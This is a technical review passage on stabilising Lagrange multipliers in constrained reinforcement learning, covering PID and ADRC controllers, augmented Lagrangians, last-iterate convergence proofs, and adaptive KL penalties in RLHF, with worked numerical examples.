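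The paper also proves that ALaM's multipliers converge. The proof assumes that reward is concave and cost is convex in the policy, that the policy reaches its best response before each multiplier update, and that the network can represent the multipliers exactly. Neural network training generally meets none of these conditions, so the evidence for ALaM is mainly experimental.

### When the policy's own problem is uneven

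The friction a is constant in the spring model, but it varies in a neural network policy. Where the penalised objective is locally non-convex, the friction is negative and the swings grow. Cheng and colleagues trace the instability of Lagrangian methods to this non-convexity. They study diffusion policies, which build an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point and can represent several distinct good actions at once.

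These policies score each action as its reward minus λ times its cost, and the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its score, so a modest change in λ can change behaviour a great deal. Suppose a risky action has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, a safe action has a reward of 1 and no cost, and the policy divides the difference between their scores by 0.2 before taking the exponential. The policy chooses the risky action 73% of the time at λ = 0.8, but only 27% of the time at λ = 1.2.

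Cheng and colleagues also add a quadratic penalty, which raises the curvature near the limit. In the spring model, adding the term (q/2)(x − d)² raises the friction from a to a + q. With a = 0.2, K_I = 1 and q = 1, the overshoot falls from 73% to about 9%. The solution doesn't change, because the added term is zero at the limit.

In the experiments, diffusion policies trained with the standard Lagrangian repeatedly violated the limit, and the multiplier λ oscillated. With the quadratic penalty, the policies reached the limit much sooner and λ settled at zero. Any remaining penalty then came from the quadratic term, so these runs are stronger evidence that the term can replace the multiplier than that it stabilizes the multiplier.

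The two papers differ on whether added curvature is enough for simpler policies. Cheng and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they added the quadratic penalty to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm whose policy spreads its actions around a single preferred one, and they attribute this to the policy's restricted form. ALaM is built on the same algorithm and did improve, but it also used a multiplier for every state and trained the multiplier differently. Neither paper tested the two explanations against each other.

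## Do better controllers for the penalty cure the oscillation?

The dual update responds only to accumulated excess cost. PID control, one of the most widely used methods in engineering, also responds to the size of the present error and to how fast it is changing. Stooke and colleagues applied it to the multiplier. After each batch of training data, their rule takes four steps:

1. Subtract the limit from the measured cost to get the excess, Δ = J_C − d.
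2. Add the excess to a running total, I ← max(0, I + Δ).
3. Measure the rise in cost since an earlier update, R = max(0, J_C − earlier J_C).
4. Set the penalty to λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D R).

With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary dual update. In the example from the previous section, cost fell from 260 to 240, 220, 200 and 180 against a limit of 200, and a K_I of 0.01 produced penalties of 0.6, 1.0, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.0. Adding a K_P of 0.02 changes them to 1.8, 1.8, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.6. The penalty is now high when cost is high, and it has fallen by two-thirds by the time cost is below the limit.

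The derivative term can raise the penalty before any violation. If cost rises from 150 to 190 and K_D is 0.01, the rise adds 0.4, the remaining room below the limit subtracts 0.2, and λ is 0.2. The term is one-sided, so it raises the penalty when cost increases but never lowers it when cost falls.

The new proportional and derivative terms both pass noise straight into the penalty, so Stooke and colleagues smooth them. The proportional term uses a running average that keeps 95% of its old value at each update. This cuts independent noise to about a sixth of its original size, but the readings in the average are then 19 updates old on average, so the term does little against swings that last only a few dozen updates. The derivative term compares costs 15 updates apart and keeps 90% of its old value at each update.

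Dividing the policy's objective by 1 + λ, as the previous section described, also makes the controller weaker as the penalty grows. Raising λ from 0 to 1 lifts the weight on cost from 0 to 50%, but raising it from 9 to 10 lifts the weight only from 90% to 91%.

### What each term does to the swings

In the previous section's one-parameter model, where x is the cost and a is the curvature of the reward, the proportional term adds directly to the friction:

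d²x/dt² + (a + K_P) dx/dt + K_I (x − d) = 0

While cost is rising, the derivative term multiplies d²x/dt² by 1 + K_D, which acts like adding weight to the spring. The table uses a = 0.2 and K_I = 1, as before, and starts as cost crosses the limit.

| Controller | Worst excess cost | Size of each swing relative to the last | Total excess over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integral only | 0.69 | 73% | 3.0 |
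| K_P = 1 | 0.40 | 9% | 0.9 |
| K_P = 1, one-sided K_D = 1 | 0.33 | 9% downwards, 23% upwards | 0.9 |
| K_P = 10 | 0.08 | No swings | 0.8 |

Extra weight alone would make the swings last longer. It helps here because it halves the speed at which cost crosses the limit, and because the one-sided rule removes the weight as soon as cost starts to fall.

With a K_P of 1, the largest stable step also rises from 0.2 to 1.2, and the longest delay in the cost readings at which the loop remains stable rises from 0.2 to about 0.84.

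However, no value of K_P can bring the total excess below 0.8. When cost settles at the limit, the proportional and derivative terms are zero, so the integral term must supply the whole penalty. The policy must therefore accumulate a total excess of at least λ*/K_I, where λ* is the final penalty. A larger K_P only spreads that excess over a longer time.

### Results in Safety Gym

On the Doggo robot's button task, a proportional gain (K_P) of 1 damped the swings at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. On Doggo's goal task, a K_P of 0.25 or 1 reduced most swings to noise level for every integral gain (K_I) above 0.0001. Reward stayed fairly high until K_I reached about 0.1.

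Stooke and colleagues then plotted final reward against the total excess over the run. Each point represents one value of K_I and averages only four runs. Some runs with proportional control combined high reward with a low level of violation that no value of K_I achieved without it. The comparison is fair because they tested the plain update over the same wide range of K_I values. Proportional control also lowered the total excess on all four tasks as long as K_I was below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated.

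On the button task, proportional control with a K_I of 0.001 damped most of the swings while moving λ much less than the fast integral control described in the previous section. The steadier λ let the policy keep learning its task at every update, which preserved the reward.

Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot on the button task. In two other tests, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 for a point robot and from 50 to 100 for a car. With the derivative term, cost rose to the new limit more gradually and overshot it less. The slower rise could help an operator who wants time to intervene.

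### Making one setting fit different reward scales

The right gains depend on the scale of the rewards, and Stooke and colleagues largely removed this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient, as the previous section mentioned. The policy follows

(1 − u) ∇J − u s ∇J_C,  with u = λ/(1 + λ) and s = |∇J| / |∇J_C|

If the reward gradient has length 6 and the cost gradient has length 2, then s is 3. At λ = 1, reward and cost each pull with strength 3. At a solution where the limit binds, the two pulls must cancel, and because scaling makes the gradients equal in length, this happens only at λ = 1. The scaling therefore gives every task roughly the same λ*, which suggests a natural starting value for λ. It also makes the minimum total violation, λ*/K_I, predictable.

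Stooke and colleagues also tried choosing s by how far, in KL divergence, the policy would move if it learned from reward alone or from cost alone. That also worked, but less consistently.

The scaling may not make λ* equal across tasks in practice. Spoor and colleagues used it in the March 2026 version of their study, and the best fixed λ still differed greatly between tasks, possibly because trainers only have noisy estimates of the two gradients. Noise lengthens both estimates, possibly by different amounts.

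### The quadratic penalty is nearly the same controller

The augmented Lagrangian adds the quadratic penalty from the previous section, (q/2)(J_C − d)², to the loss the policy minimises. The policy's gradient is then the same as under an ordinary penalty with weight λ + q(J_C − d). Proportional control with K_P = q produces the same weight, so the two methods give the same damping in the one-parameter model.

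Under both the quadratic penalty and proportional control, the damping includes an extra term that depends on the curvature of the cost and can be negative. Stooke and colleagues attribute this term only to the quadratic penalty and argue that proportional control therefore has an advantage. The term is harder to see under proportional control because λ, which multiplies the curvature of the cost, already includes the proportional part.

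*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) establishes the equivalence formally, where PI means PID without the derivative term. The result also connects to the optimistic updates described earlier. From one update to the next, a PI controller changes λ by

K_I Δ + K_P (Δ − previous Δ)

When K_P equals K_I, PI control of the multiplier is exactly an optimistic update. The experiment by Li and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter language model used optimism only for the multiplier, so it was in effect a test of PI control.

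PI control is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian only if the policy takes one gradient step for each update of λ. Stooke and colleagues' policy took eight steps per update. Under PI control, λ stays fixed during those steps, even if the first few have already removed the violation. The augmented Lagrangian's quadratic penalty would weaken as cost fell, provided the learner could re-estimate cost between steps. When the policy takes more than one step per update, the 2025 paper recommends using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly, because PI control may fail to find some solutions.

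The paper also explains that a larger damping strength, K_P, makes more solutions reachable but can slow learning. Training can settle at a solution where the policy's own curvature is −0.5 only if K_P is above 0.5. But a larger K_P also makes the problem much steeper in one direction than in the others. With a K_P of 100, the steep direction limits the step size to about 0.02, which slows learning in every other direction.

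PI control is easier to add to existing code than a quadratic penalty, which changes the policy's objective. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) treats the policy's update as a black box that takes in λ and returns a new policy. It assumes only that a higher λ makes the update put more weight on reducing violations.

### A moving target and an observer

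PID gains that suit one task often fail on another. Zhang and colleagues use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) to try to avoid retuning for each task.

The first is a target that tightens gradually. Early in training, cost may be far above the limit, and a controller that tries to close the whole gap at once is likely to overshoot. ADRC instead starts the target at the current cost and moves it smoothly towards d. If cost starts at J₀ and is not yet changing, the target after t updates is

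d + (J₀ − d)(1 + ht) e^(−ht)

where h sets the speed. With a starting cost of 75, a limit of 25 and h = 0.1, the target is 62 after 10 updates, 45 after 20 and 27 after 50. This deliberately permits some violation early on.

The other change is an observer, which continuously estimates how much factors other than the penalty, such as the policy's pursuit of reward, push cost up or down. The controller adds this estimate to λ to cancel their effect. The observer tracks changes more closely when its speed, v, is higher.

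When Zhang and colleagues substitute the observer into the controller, the result is a PID rule applied to the moving target, plus a small correction for the target's own motion. Its gains are

K_P = k₁ + v k₂,  K_I = v k₁  and  K_D = k₂ + v

where k₁ and k₂ are settings that the user chooses. At any fixed v, then, the observer adds nothing that a PID controller with the right gains could not do. What is new is the moving target and the fact that v, and with it all three gains, adapts during training.

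The adaptation relies on a lower bound for v that guarantees stability in a simplified model. In that model the penalty changes the acceleration of the cost, whereas in the spring model it changes the speed. To compute the bound, the algorithm estimates the system's sensitivity from ratios of small changes in the measured cost, and it keeps the largest ratio so far. A single noisy reading could therefore raise the gains for the rest of the run.

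### How much ADRC reduced violations

Zhang and colleagues tested the plain update, PID and ADRC with four learning algorithms, using five runs each and a cost limit of 25. PPO and TRPO learn only from the current policy's experience, while DDPG and TD3 also learn from stored experience. The table shows the share of training episodes that exceeded the limit on RacecarGoal, in which a simulated racing car drives to goals among hazards. The figures after ± are the spread across runs.

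| Learning algorithm | Plain update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81% ± 19 | 72% ± 25 | 47% ± 22 |
| TRPO | 64% ± 23 | 49% ± 15 | 34% ± 8 |
| DDPG | 71% ± 9 | 72% ± 4 | 68% ± 6 |
| TD3 | 75% ± 2 | 73% ± 6 | 71% ± 3 |

ADRC has the lowest average in every row, but the benefit is large only for PPO and TRPO, and even there the runs vary a lot. If the spreads are standard deviations, the 25-point gap between PID and ADRC with PPO has a standard error of about 15 points.

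Results on other tasks are mixed. When the racing car had to press buttons, DDPG exceeded the limit in 76% of episodes with the plain update, 88% with PID and 85% with ADRC. With PPO, PID did worse than the plain update on two of the four tasks the paper highlights. But when a four-legged robot had to circle, ADRC cut TD3's violation rate from 31% to almost zero.

The paper's abstract reports a much larger effect, with reductions of up to 74% in the violation rate, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost. These figures match one comparison, between PID and ADRC for PPO on RacecarGoal with k₁ = 0.01, the best of three values tried. The violation rate there fell from 79.25% to 20.43%, a relative reduction of 74%, but the paper gives no spread for either number. The averages in the table above imply a reduction of only 35%.

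The data may also contain a mistake. An appendix lists the same 20.43% for a different algorithm and task, TRPO with a car pushing a box. For PPO on RacecarGoal at that k₁, it lists 23.83%, which would make the reduction 70%.

ADRC still needs tuning. For PPO on RacecarGoal, the violation rate was 20% with k₁ = 0.01, 33% with 0.1 and 70% with 1. On the box-pushing task, ADRC with k₁ = 1 violated the limit in 86% of episodes, compared with 67% for PID and 46% for the plain update. The violation rate also depends on the speed of the target, and ranged from 33% to 63% on RacecarGoal as h varied from 0.05 to 0.25.

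For PPO and TRPO, the PID baseline used K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.01 on every task. ADRC's equivalent gains, with its default settings and v = 1, are 0.11, 0.1 and 1.01, so its derivative gain is about a hundred times larger. Part of ADRC's advantage may come from larger gains that a better-tuned PID controller could also use.

One experiment helps to separate these explanations. For PPO on RacecarGoal, the violation rate was 33% with full ADRC and 79% with PID. Two other versions each removed one part of ADRC. One kept the moving target but fixed the gains at the PID values, and the other kept the adaptive gains but fixed the target at 25. Their rates were 54% and 65%, though the main text and the appendix differ on which version had which rate. Removing either part increased violations, so both contributed.

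Reducing violations sometimes lowers reward. On a task that limits a hopping robot's speed, TRPO with PID exceeded the limit in 39% of episodes and earned a reward of 1,448, while TRPO with ADRC exceeded it in 1% and earned 1,081. The average cost with ADRC was 12, less than half of what the limit allowed. On a swimming task, however, ADRC reduced violations and raised reward from 28 to 36.

### Where PI control did not help

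Spoor and colleagues were more sceptical. In the March 2026 version of their study, which covers 2,480 training runs on eight tasks, no update rule was best throughout.

The first version, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025), tested only four tasks, all with a point robot and a cost limit of 25, and did not use gradient-ratio scaling. The table shows the share of training steps over the limit, counted from when cost first fell to it, and the best reward earned within the limit.

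| Task | Over the limit, plain update | Over the limit, PI | Best reward, plain update | Best reward, PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% | 47.0 | 47.8 |
| Goal | 47.3% | Never reached the limit | 18.8 | None |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% | 3.0 | 3.6 |

PI control made λ much steadier on these tasks but did not reliably reduce violations. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PI control shifts the stability problem to the choice of gains rather than solving it.

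They acknowledge that they tested only one set of gains, and those gains were very small. Both versions used 0.0001 for K_P and K_I and no derivative term. When cost is 25 above the limit, the proportional term adds only 0.0025 to λ, so it provides almost no damping. The integral term adds another 0.0025 at each update, so it takes 400 updates to bring λ to 1. At 20,000 steps per update, a run of ten million steps has only 500 updates.

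The plain update changed λ far faster than PI control did. Its learning rate was 0.035, as in the SafePO example in the previous section, so even if Adam held each change to about 0.035, λ would reach 1 in about 29 updates. The experiment therefore mostly compared a fast integral controller with a slow one. The spring model predicts a smooth penalty and a long initial violation for the slow one. This fits the goal task, where PI control never brought cost down to the limit.

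Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, also found PID insufficient, because λ kept oscillating when they used it in an algorithm that learns from stored experience. They replaced the running total with a weighted average of past excesses, I ← I + w(Δ − I), which prevents windup by giving old violations less weight over time.

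The average forgets past excess, so it can't sustain a penalty once cost returns to the limit. If the required penalty λ* is 0.8 and both K_P and K_I are 1, cost settles 0.4 above the limit. The paper's algorithm listing gives a different rule, in which the average can rise but never fall, so a bad start would raise the penalty permanently. The full method violated the limit less often than its competitors on two tasks, but it also changed how the policy explores and estimates cost, so the result doesn't show how much the new controller helped.

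*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) presents a regularised method with a weaker form of forgetting. Its dual update subtracts a small multiple of λ at each step. This damps the multiplier but leaves a permanent excess over the limit, equal to that multiple of λ, which they propose to offset by tightening the limit in advance. The next section covers their convergence theorems.

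### Why the results disagree

Different gains are the best-supported explanation for the conflict between Stooke's and Spoor's results. Both groups trained a point robot to reach goals with a cost limit of 25. Stooke and colleagues used a K_P of 0.25 or 1 and reduced the violations, while Spoor and colleagues used 0.0001 and never reached the limit. Stooke's settings also list a cost scaling of one tenth. If this applied to the controller's input, their effective gains were 0.025 and 0.1, still at least 250 times Spoor's. The two groups also used different networks and software, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

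The cost limit probably matters less. Stooke and colleagues saw improvements at limits from 25 to 200, and the tests where PI or PID control failed used limits in or just below that range.

The learning algorithm may matter too. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on RacecarGoal, PID helped PPO and TRPO somewhat but made almost no difference to DDPG and TD3, which learn from stored experience. The paper lists PID gains only for PPO and TRPO, so different gains could be part of the reason. Zhang, Lin and colleagues' failure with PID also involved stored experience. Cheng and colleagues pointed out that such data give a biased estimate of the current policy's cost, and responding faster to a biased estimate may not help. The results for the circling robot show that this isn't a general rule.

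The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. If one run exceeds the limit by 2 in half of 1,000 updates and another exceeds it by 100 in a tenth of them, the first has five times the violation rate but a tenth of the total excess. Zhang and colleagues' measure, the share of episodes over the limit, also counts against policies that use the full allowance. A policy whose average cost is exactly at the limit may exceed it in about half its episodes, so a controller can improve its score just by being more cautious. Spoor's measure ignores everything before cost first reaches the limit, which hides the main drawback of a slow penalty.

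Spoor and colleagues also question whether violations during training should be the main concern. The plain update let the policy pursue reward first and correct its cost later, and on two tasks the policy earned more reward than one trained with the best fixed λ. In a simulator, where early violations do no harm, a developer can deploy the best policy from the run. But choosing a policy by its measured cost is risky. If the limit is 200 and the measurements have a standard deviation of 10, a policy with a true cost of 205 will appear safe about 31% of the time.

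## Is the final policy safe, or only the average over training?

The controllers in the previous section try to stop the swings in cost. The classical theory of Lagrangian training allows for these swings and gives a guarantee only for the mixture policy, which picks one of the run's policies at random at the start of each episode. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states that, for a permitted error ε and after enough updates, the mixture's expected reward is at most ε below that of the best safe policy, and the mixture violates the safety limit by at most ε.

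Suppose the cost limit is 200 and training alternates between policies with costs of 0 and 400. Drawing one of these policies at random for each episode gives an average cost of 200, which meets the limit. But if a developer draws only once and installs that policy on a robot, there is a 50% chance that the robot has a cost of 400 in every episode.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of adding up violations. The weak total lets safe episodes cancel unsafe ones, while the strong total, like Stooke and colleagues' score, does not. Over 1,000 episodes of the alternating run, the weak total is 0 and the strong total is 100,000. Before this paper, the known guarantees for computationally practical methods that update the policy and multiplier together covered only the weak total.

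In a small problem, a developer can turn the mixture into one policy by recording how often it takes each action in each state and storing those frequencies in a table as probabilities. A neural network doesn't store its probabilities in a table like this. In a two-state problem in *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023), the average of table-based policies reached the solution, but averaging the weights of network policies did not.

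### Why the best policy may have to be random

Finding the right multiplier, λ*, and then training a policy against it can produce the wrong policy. Once λ is fixed, the task is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a best policy that involves no randomness, whereas the best policy under a cost limit may need randomness.

Lu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two options. The first arm pays 1 and the second pays nothing, but the policy must choose the second at least 70% of the time. Equivalently, the first arm has a cost of 1 and the cost limit is 0.3. If p is the probability of choosing this risky arm, the Lagrangian is

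L = p − λ(p − 0.3)

The best safe policy has p = 0.3. But when λ is below 1, the policy scores highest by always taking the risky arm, and when λ is above 1, by never taking it. At λ* = 1, every value of p gives the same score, 0.3, so the multiplier does not push the policy toward p = 0.3.

The curvature of the reward supplied the friction in the spring model, but here reward and cost are both linear in p, so there is no friction. Many real tasks are less extreme, because a robot can often meet its limit by moving a little more slowly, without randomising. Very strict or very loose limits also avoid oscillation, because either cost or reward then dominates. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the limits in one popular benchmark had been chosen to be extreme for this reason, so good results there are weak evidence of stability elsewhere.

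### The bandit under plain updates

Lu and colleagues ran a standard method on the bandit, with step sizes chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Each update multiplies the odds of the risky arm, p/(1 − p), by 4^(1 − λ) and adds 0.063(p − 0.3) to λ.

Training starts with p = 0.5 and λ = 0. The first update multiplies the odds by 4, which raises p to 0.8, while λ rises only to 0.013. The next two updates raise p to 0.94 and 0.98, and λ to 0.044 and 0.085. The policy now takes the risky arm almost every time, but λ takes about 20 more updates to reach 1. By then the odds are tens of millions to one, and they don't return to even until λ reaches about 2.

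The policy then overshoots in the other direction, and for more than 110 updates it almost never takes the risky arm. After 168 updates, p is 0.53 and λ is 0, almost exactly where they began, and the loop repeats. The average p over the loop is 0.29, so the mixture meets the limit. But 49 of the 168 policies break it, and most of those take the risky arm nearly every time. Over 100 choices, the best safe policy would take the risky arm about 30 times, give or take 5. A policy drawn once from this run would usually take it either about 100 times or not at all.

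### Regularising the policy and the multiplier

One way to get a guarantee for the last iterate is to add curvature to both sides. Ding and colleagues add two terms to the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) + μH(π) + (μ/2)λ²

H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. For two arms, it is 0 if the policy always takes the same one and 0.69 if it takes each half the time. The last term shrinks λ slightly, as described in the previous section.

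In the bandit, the policy's best reply is now p/(1 − p) = e^((1 − λ)/μ). With μ = 0.01, p falls smoothly from 0.73 at λ = 0.99 to 0.27 at λ = 1.01, instead of jumping from 1 to 0. The table compares the plain method with Lu and colleagues' regularised method, using their settings for the bandit.

| Update | λ, plain | p, plain | λ, regularised | p, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
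| 24 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 49 | 2.09 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 108 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 168 | 0 | 0.53 | 1.01 | 0.31 |

The regularised pair settles, but at p = 0.31, slightly over the limit. With μ = 0.1 it would settle at 0.40.

Ding and colleagues prove that the last policy comes within ε of the best safe one after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε⁶, apart from logarithmic factors. Their theorem covers one constraint and requires every action to have a minimum probability. Müller and colleagues extend the result to any number of constraints and drop the minimum-probability requirement, but their bound on the number of updates grows as 1/ε¹⁰ and applies to episodes of fixed length.

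### Optimistic updates

Ding and colleagues also analyse optimistic updates, which need no added terms and so don't shift the solution. Each update shrinks the distance to a solution by a constant factor, which is much faster than the regularised bound when ε is small. In their small experiment, this method barely oscillated and earned the most reward. PID control was also steady but earned much less.

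The theorem requires every state to be a possible starting state, which excludes a robot that always starts from its charging station. It also requires all the best policies to visit any given state equally often, which excludes many tasks with two equally good routes. The constant factor can be extremely close to 1, because it depends on the cube of the smallest starting probability. If that probability is 1%, the cube alone multiplies the bound on the number of updates by a million.

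Moskovitz and colleagues prove convergence under weaker conditions but give no rate for the general case. They also prove that making only one side optimistic isn't always enough when both sides update simultaneously. An optimistic multiplier was enough in the earlier xy example, but the two sides didn't update simultaneously there.

### Dual descent

Dual descent puts the two-timescale argument into practice by nearly solving the policy's problem before each change to λ.

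Without entropy, this still fails on the bandit. The best reply's score, plotted against λ, is V-shaped, with a slope of −0.7 below λ = 1 and 0.3 above it. Suppose the policy always plays its exact best reply, K_I is 0.1 and λ starts at 0.955. The policy takes the risky arm, so λ rises by 0.07 to 1.025. The policy then switches to the safe arm, and λ falls by 0.03 to 0.995. λ then moves to 1.065, 1.035, 1.005 and 0.975. It stays within 0.065 of the right value, 1, but the policy keeps switching between p = 1 and p = 0. Solving the policy's problem more accurately would not help. Entropy rounds off the point of the V, which gives the policy a unique best reply at the bottom.

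Lu and colleagues show that the policy's problem need not be nearly solved each time. A few policy steps are enough, or even one, because a small change in λ moves the best reply only slightly. If the policy starts close to its best reply, each step roughly squares the remaining error, so an error of 0.1 might become 0.01 and then 0.0001. With n policy steps per multiplier step, the total number of policy-gradient evaluations (calculations of how to improve the policy) grows as

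1/ε^(2 + 3/2ⁿ)

The exponent is 3.5 for one policy step, 2.75 for two and 2.375 for three, and it approaches 2 as the number of steps increases. The table shows how much the bounds grow when ε falls from 0.1 to 0.01. It includes logarithmic factors only in the optimistic method's bound.

| Method | Growth in computation |
|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, regularised | 10 billion times |
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1 million times |
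| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | 4 times, with a possibly enormous constant |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step | 3,200 times |
| Lu and colleagues, two policy steps | 560 times |
| Lu and colleagues, policy problem nearly solved | 100 times |

These are upper bounds, so a method may do better in practice. Lu and colleagues do not require every state to be a possible starting state. Like the other methods, theirs relies on the Slater condition, which requires that some policy can stay strictly below the limits. The rates in the table also assume that the learner knows each policy's expected reward and cost exactly, whereas real training estimates them from sampled episodes.

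The guarantee covers a policy that the method rebuilds at the end by training against a fixed λ, not strictly the last policy of the run. This works because entropy makes the best response to that λ unique.

The bandit is an easy test of the method because it has no later states to consider. A single policy step finds the exact best reply to λ, so the policy never lags behind it. Lu and colleagues also tested two small grid worlds, with 21 and 25 states, where their method converged faster than five others and did not oscillate.

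### From tables to deep networks

Most of these theorems assume a table with a separate probability for every action in every state, which is impossible when the state is a camera image. Some extend to log-linear policies, which score each action by adding up fixed features with learned weights, and then turn the scores into probabilities. The theorems don't cover deep networks, because those also learn the features.

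Even for log-linear policies, Lu and colleagues need features that can represent the value of every action to within about ε⁴ to reach an error of ε. When ε is 0.1, that is 0.0001. In an earlier paper, *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026), the same team needed ε¹⁶ and wrote that they knew of no existing last-iterate algorithm that both had guarantees and was practical for large problems. In the October paper, they leave large control tasks and more general policies to future work.

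Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, remove a different restriction by having the learner explore an unknown environment and allowing its value estimates to come from a broad class of functions. The policy is still log-linear. For the table-based case, they reduce the bound on the number of episodes from 1/ε¹⁴ to 1/ε⁶.

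The best evidence for deep networks is experimental. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. With plain updates, a single run swung between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which earned little reward. The average over several runs looked stable because the runs swung at different times, so their swings cancelled out. With optimistic updates for both the policy and the enforcer, the walker learned to move on its knees, which satisfied both goals.

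On five tasks chosen because standard methods oscillate on them, the optimistic method scored higher at the end of training than plain updates, PID control or a fixed multiplier. The score was reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit, so a high score doesn't show that the final policy was safe. In the bandit, with a penalty weight of 1, a policy that always takes the risky arm would score 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, the same as the best safe policy. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for the deep-network version.

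### Safe at the end or safe throughout

A last-iterate guarantee doesn't limit violations earlier in training. In the bandit, the regularised method takes the risky arm almost every time for about 140 updates. After 168 updates, its total excess is about 102, against 33 for the plain method. The plain method's total later becomes the larger one only because that method keeps returning to the risky arm. After 950 updates, the total is about 200 for the plain method and 110 for the regularised one.

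The regularised method starts badly because its multiplier, λ, changes slowly. The theorems reach a small final error, ε, by making the multiplier's step size, K_I, small. This raises the minimum total excess, which is λ*/K_I if λ starts at zero. With one policy step per multiplier step, Lu and colleagues set K_I in proportion to ε^2.5, so making the final error ten times smaller raises that minimum about 316-fold.

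Müller and colleagues gave the first guarantee on the strong total for an efficient method of this kind. Their bound grows as K^0.93 over K episodes, so the share of episodes that exceed a limit by more than a given amount shrinks toward zero, but very slowly. If the constants in the bound were 1, guaranteeing that at most 10% of episodes exceeded the limit by 0.1 would take more than 10²⁸ episodes.

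Müller and colleagues' simulations were more encouraging. On a random problem with five states, plain updates kept breaking the limit throughout training, while the regularised method settled. Changing the learning rate affected the speed of the plain method's oscillations but not their size. The team chose the settings by trial and error because those from their theorem would have needed many episodes to show a benefit.

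*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reduced the growth to about √K with a multiplier that is zero when the estimated cost is within the limit and very large otherwise. The policy learns with an algorithm designed for rewards that change unpredictably. A bound on the total still doesn't guarantee that the last policy is safe, because the last episode could be one of the few bad ones.

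Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, obtain both guarantees by adding a safety margin to a regularised method. The margin starts large, while the learner knows little, and shrinks no faster than the expected errors. As a result, the strong total violation barely grows with the number of episodes, and the last policy converges. However, the method gives up reward to achieve this. Over a million episodes, again with constants of 1, the bound on the total reward lost is about 100,000, compared with 1,000 for Stradi and colleagues' method.

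Müller and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee safety in every episode if it starts with no knowledge of the environment, because the learner can't know that an action is unsafe before trying it. A simulator or a known safe policy can supply some of that knowledge. The guarantees on the strong total also rely on counting how often the learner has tried each action in each state, which a robot with continuously varying positions can't do directly.

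## How do adaptive penalties behave when a language model is trained?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns to write replies that score highly with a reward model trained on human comparisons. A penalty on KL divergence usually keeps the language model close to the model it started from.

The penalty needs a weight, β, and a good weight is hard to guess. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, compared fixed weights using human ratings of the replies. Ratings were poor at weights of 0 and 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. In *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023), a seven-billion-parameter model got the highest reward at a weight of 0.2, at least ten times higher. With an adaptive rule, the developer chooses a target for the divergence, and the rule adjusts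 the weight to meet it.

### Why the "proportional" rule is integral control

The rule of Ziegler and colleagues, from the first section, is

β ← β(1 + K e)

where e is the relative error in KL, clipped to ±0.2, and the gain K is 0.1. They call this a log-space proportional controller, because each change in ln β is proportional to the error. But the policy responds to the level of β, not to its latest change. Since ln(1 + K e) is close to K e, the level is

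ln β ≈ starting value + K × (sum of all the errors so far)

This applies the dual update's integral control to the logarithm of the penalty. Suppose the target is 10, β starts at 0.1, and KL is 12, 11, 10 and 9 over four updates. β becomes 0.102, 0.103, 0.103 and 0.102. It peaks as KL returns to the target, just as λ peaks when cost returns to its limit.

### A toy model of β and KL

Suppose the reward model's scores for the original model's replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best policy against a penalty β multiplies the probability of each reply with score r by e^(r/β) and rescales. This moves the whole curve up by σ²/β without changing its width, so at the optimum

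KL = σ²/(2β²)

Halving β always quadruples the KL divergence. With σ = 1, for example, the KL is 2 when β is 0.5 and 8 when β is 0.25.

The policy takes time to get there. Suppose each update closes a fraction g of the gap between ln KL and its value at the optimum for the current β. Let k and b be the distances of ln KL and ln β from their final values. For small distances,

dk/dt = −g(k + 2b)  and  db/dt = K k

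Combining these gives

d²k/dt² + g dk/dt + 2gK k = 0

The system again behaves like a weight on a spring, with friction g and stiffness 2gK, so its damping ratio is √(g/(8K)). If the policy closes 5% of the gap per update (g = 0.05) and K is 0.1, the ratio is 0.25, and log KL overshoots a small change in its target by 44% of that change. For example, if a developer raised the KL target from 10 to 11, KL would peak near 11.5.

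| Gain K | Damping ratio | Overshoot in log KL | Fewest updates for β to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 57% | 18 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 44% | 35 |
| 0.02 | 0.56 | 12% | 174 |
| 0.00625 | 1 | None | 555 |

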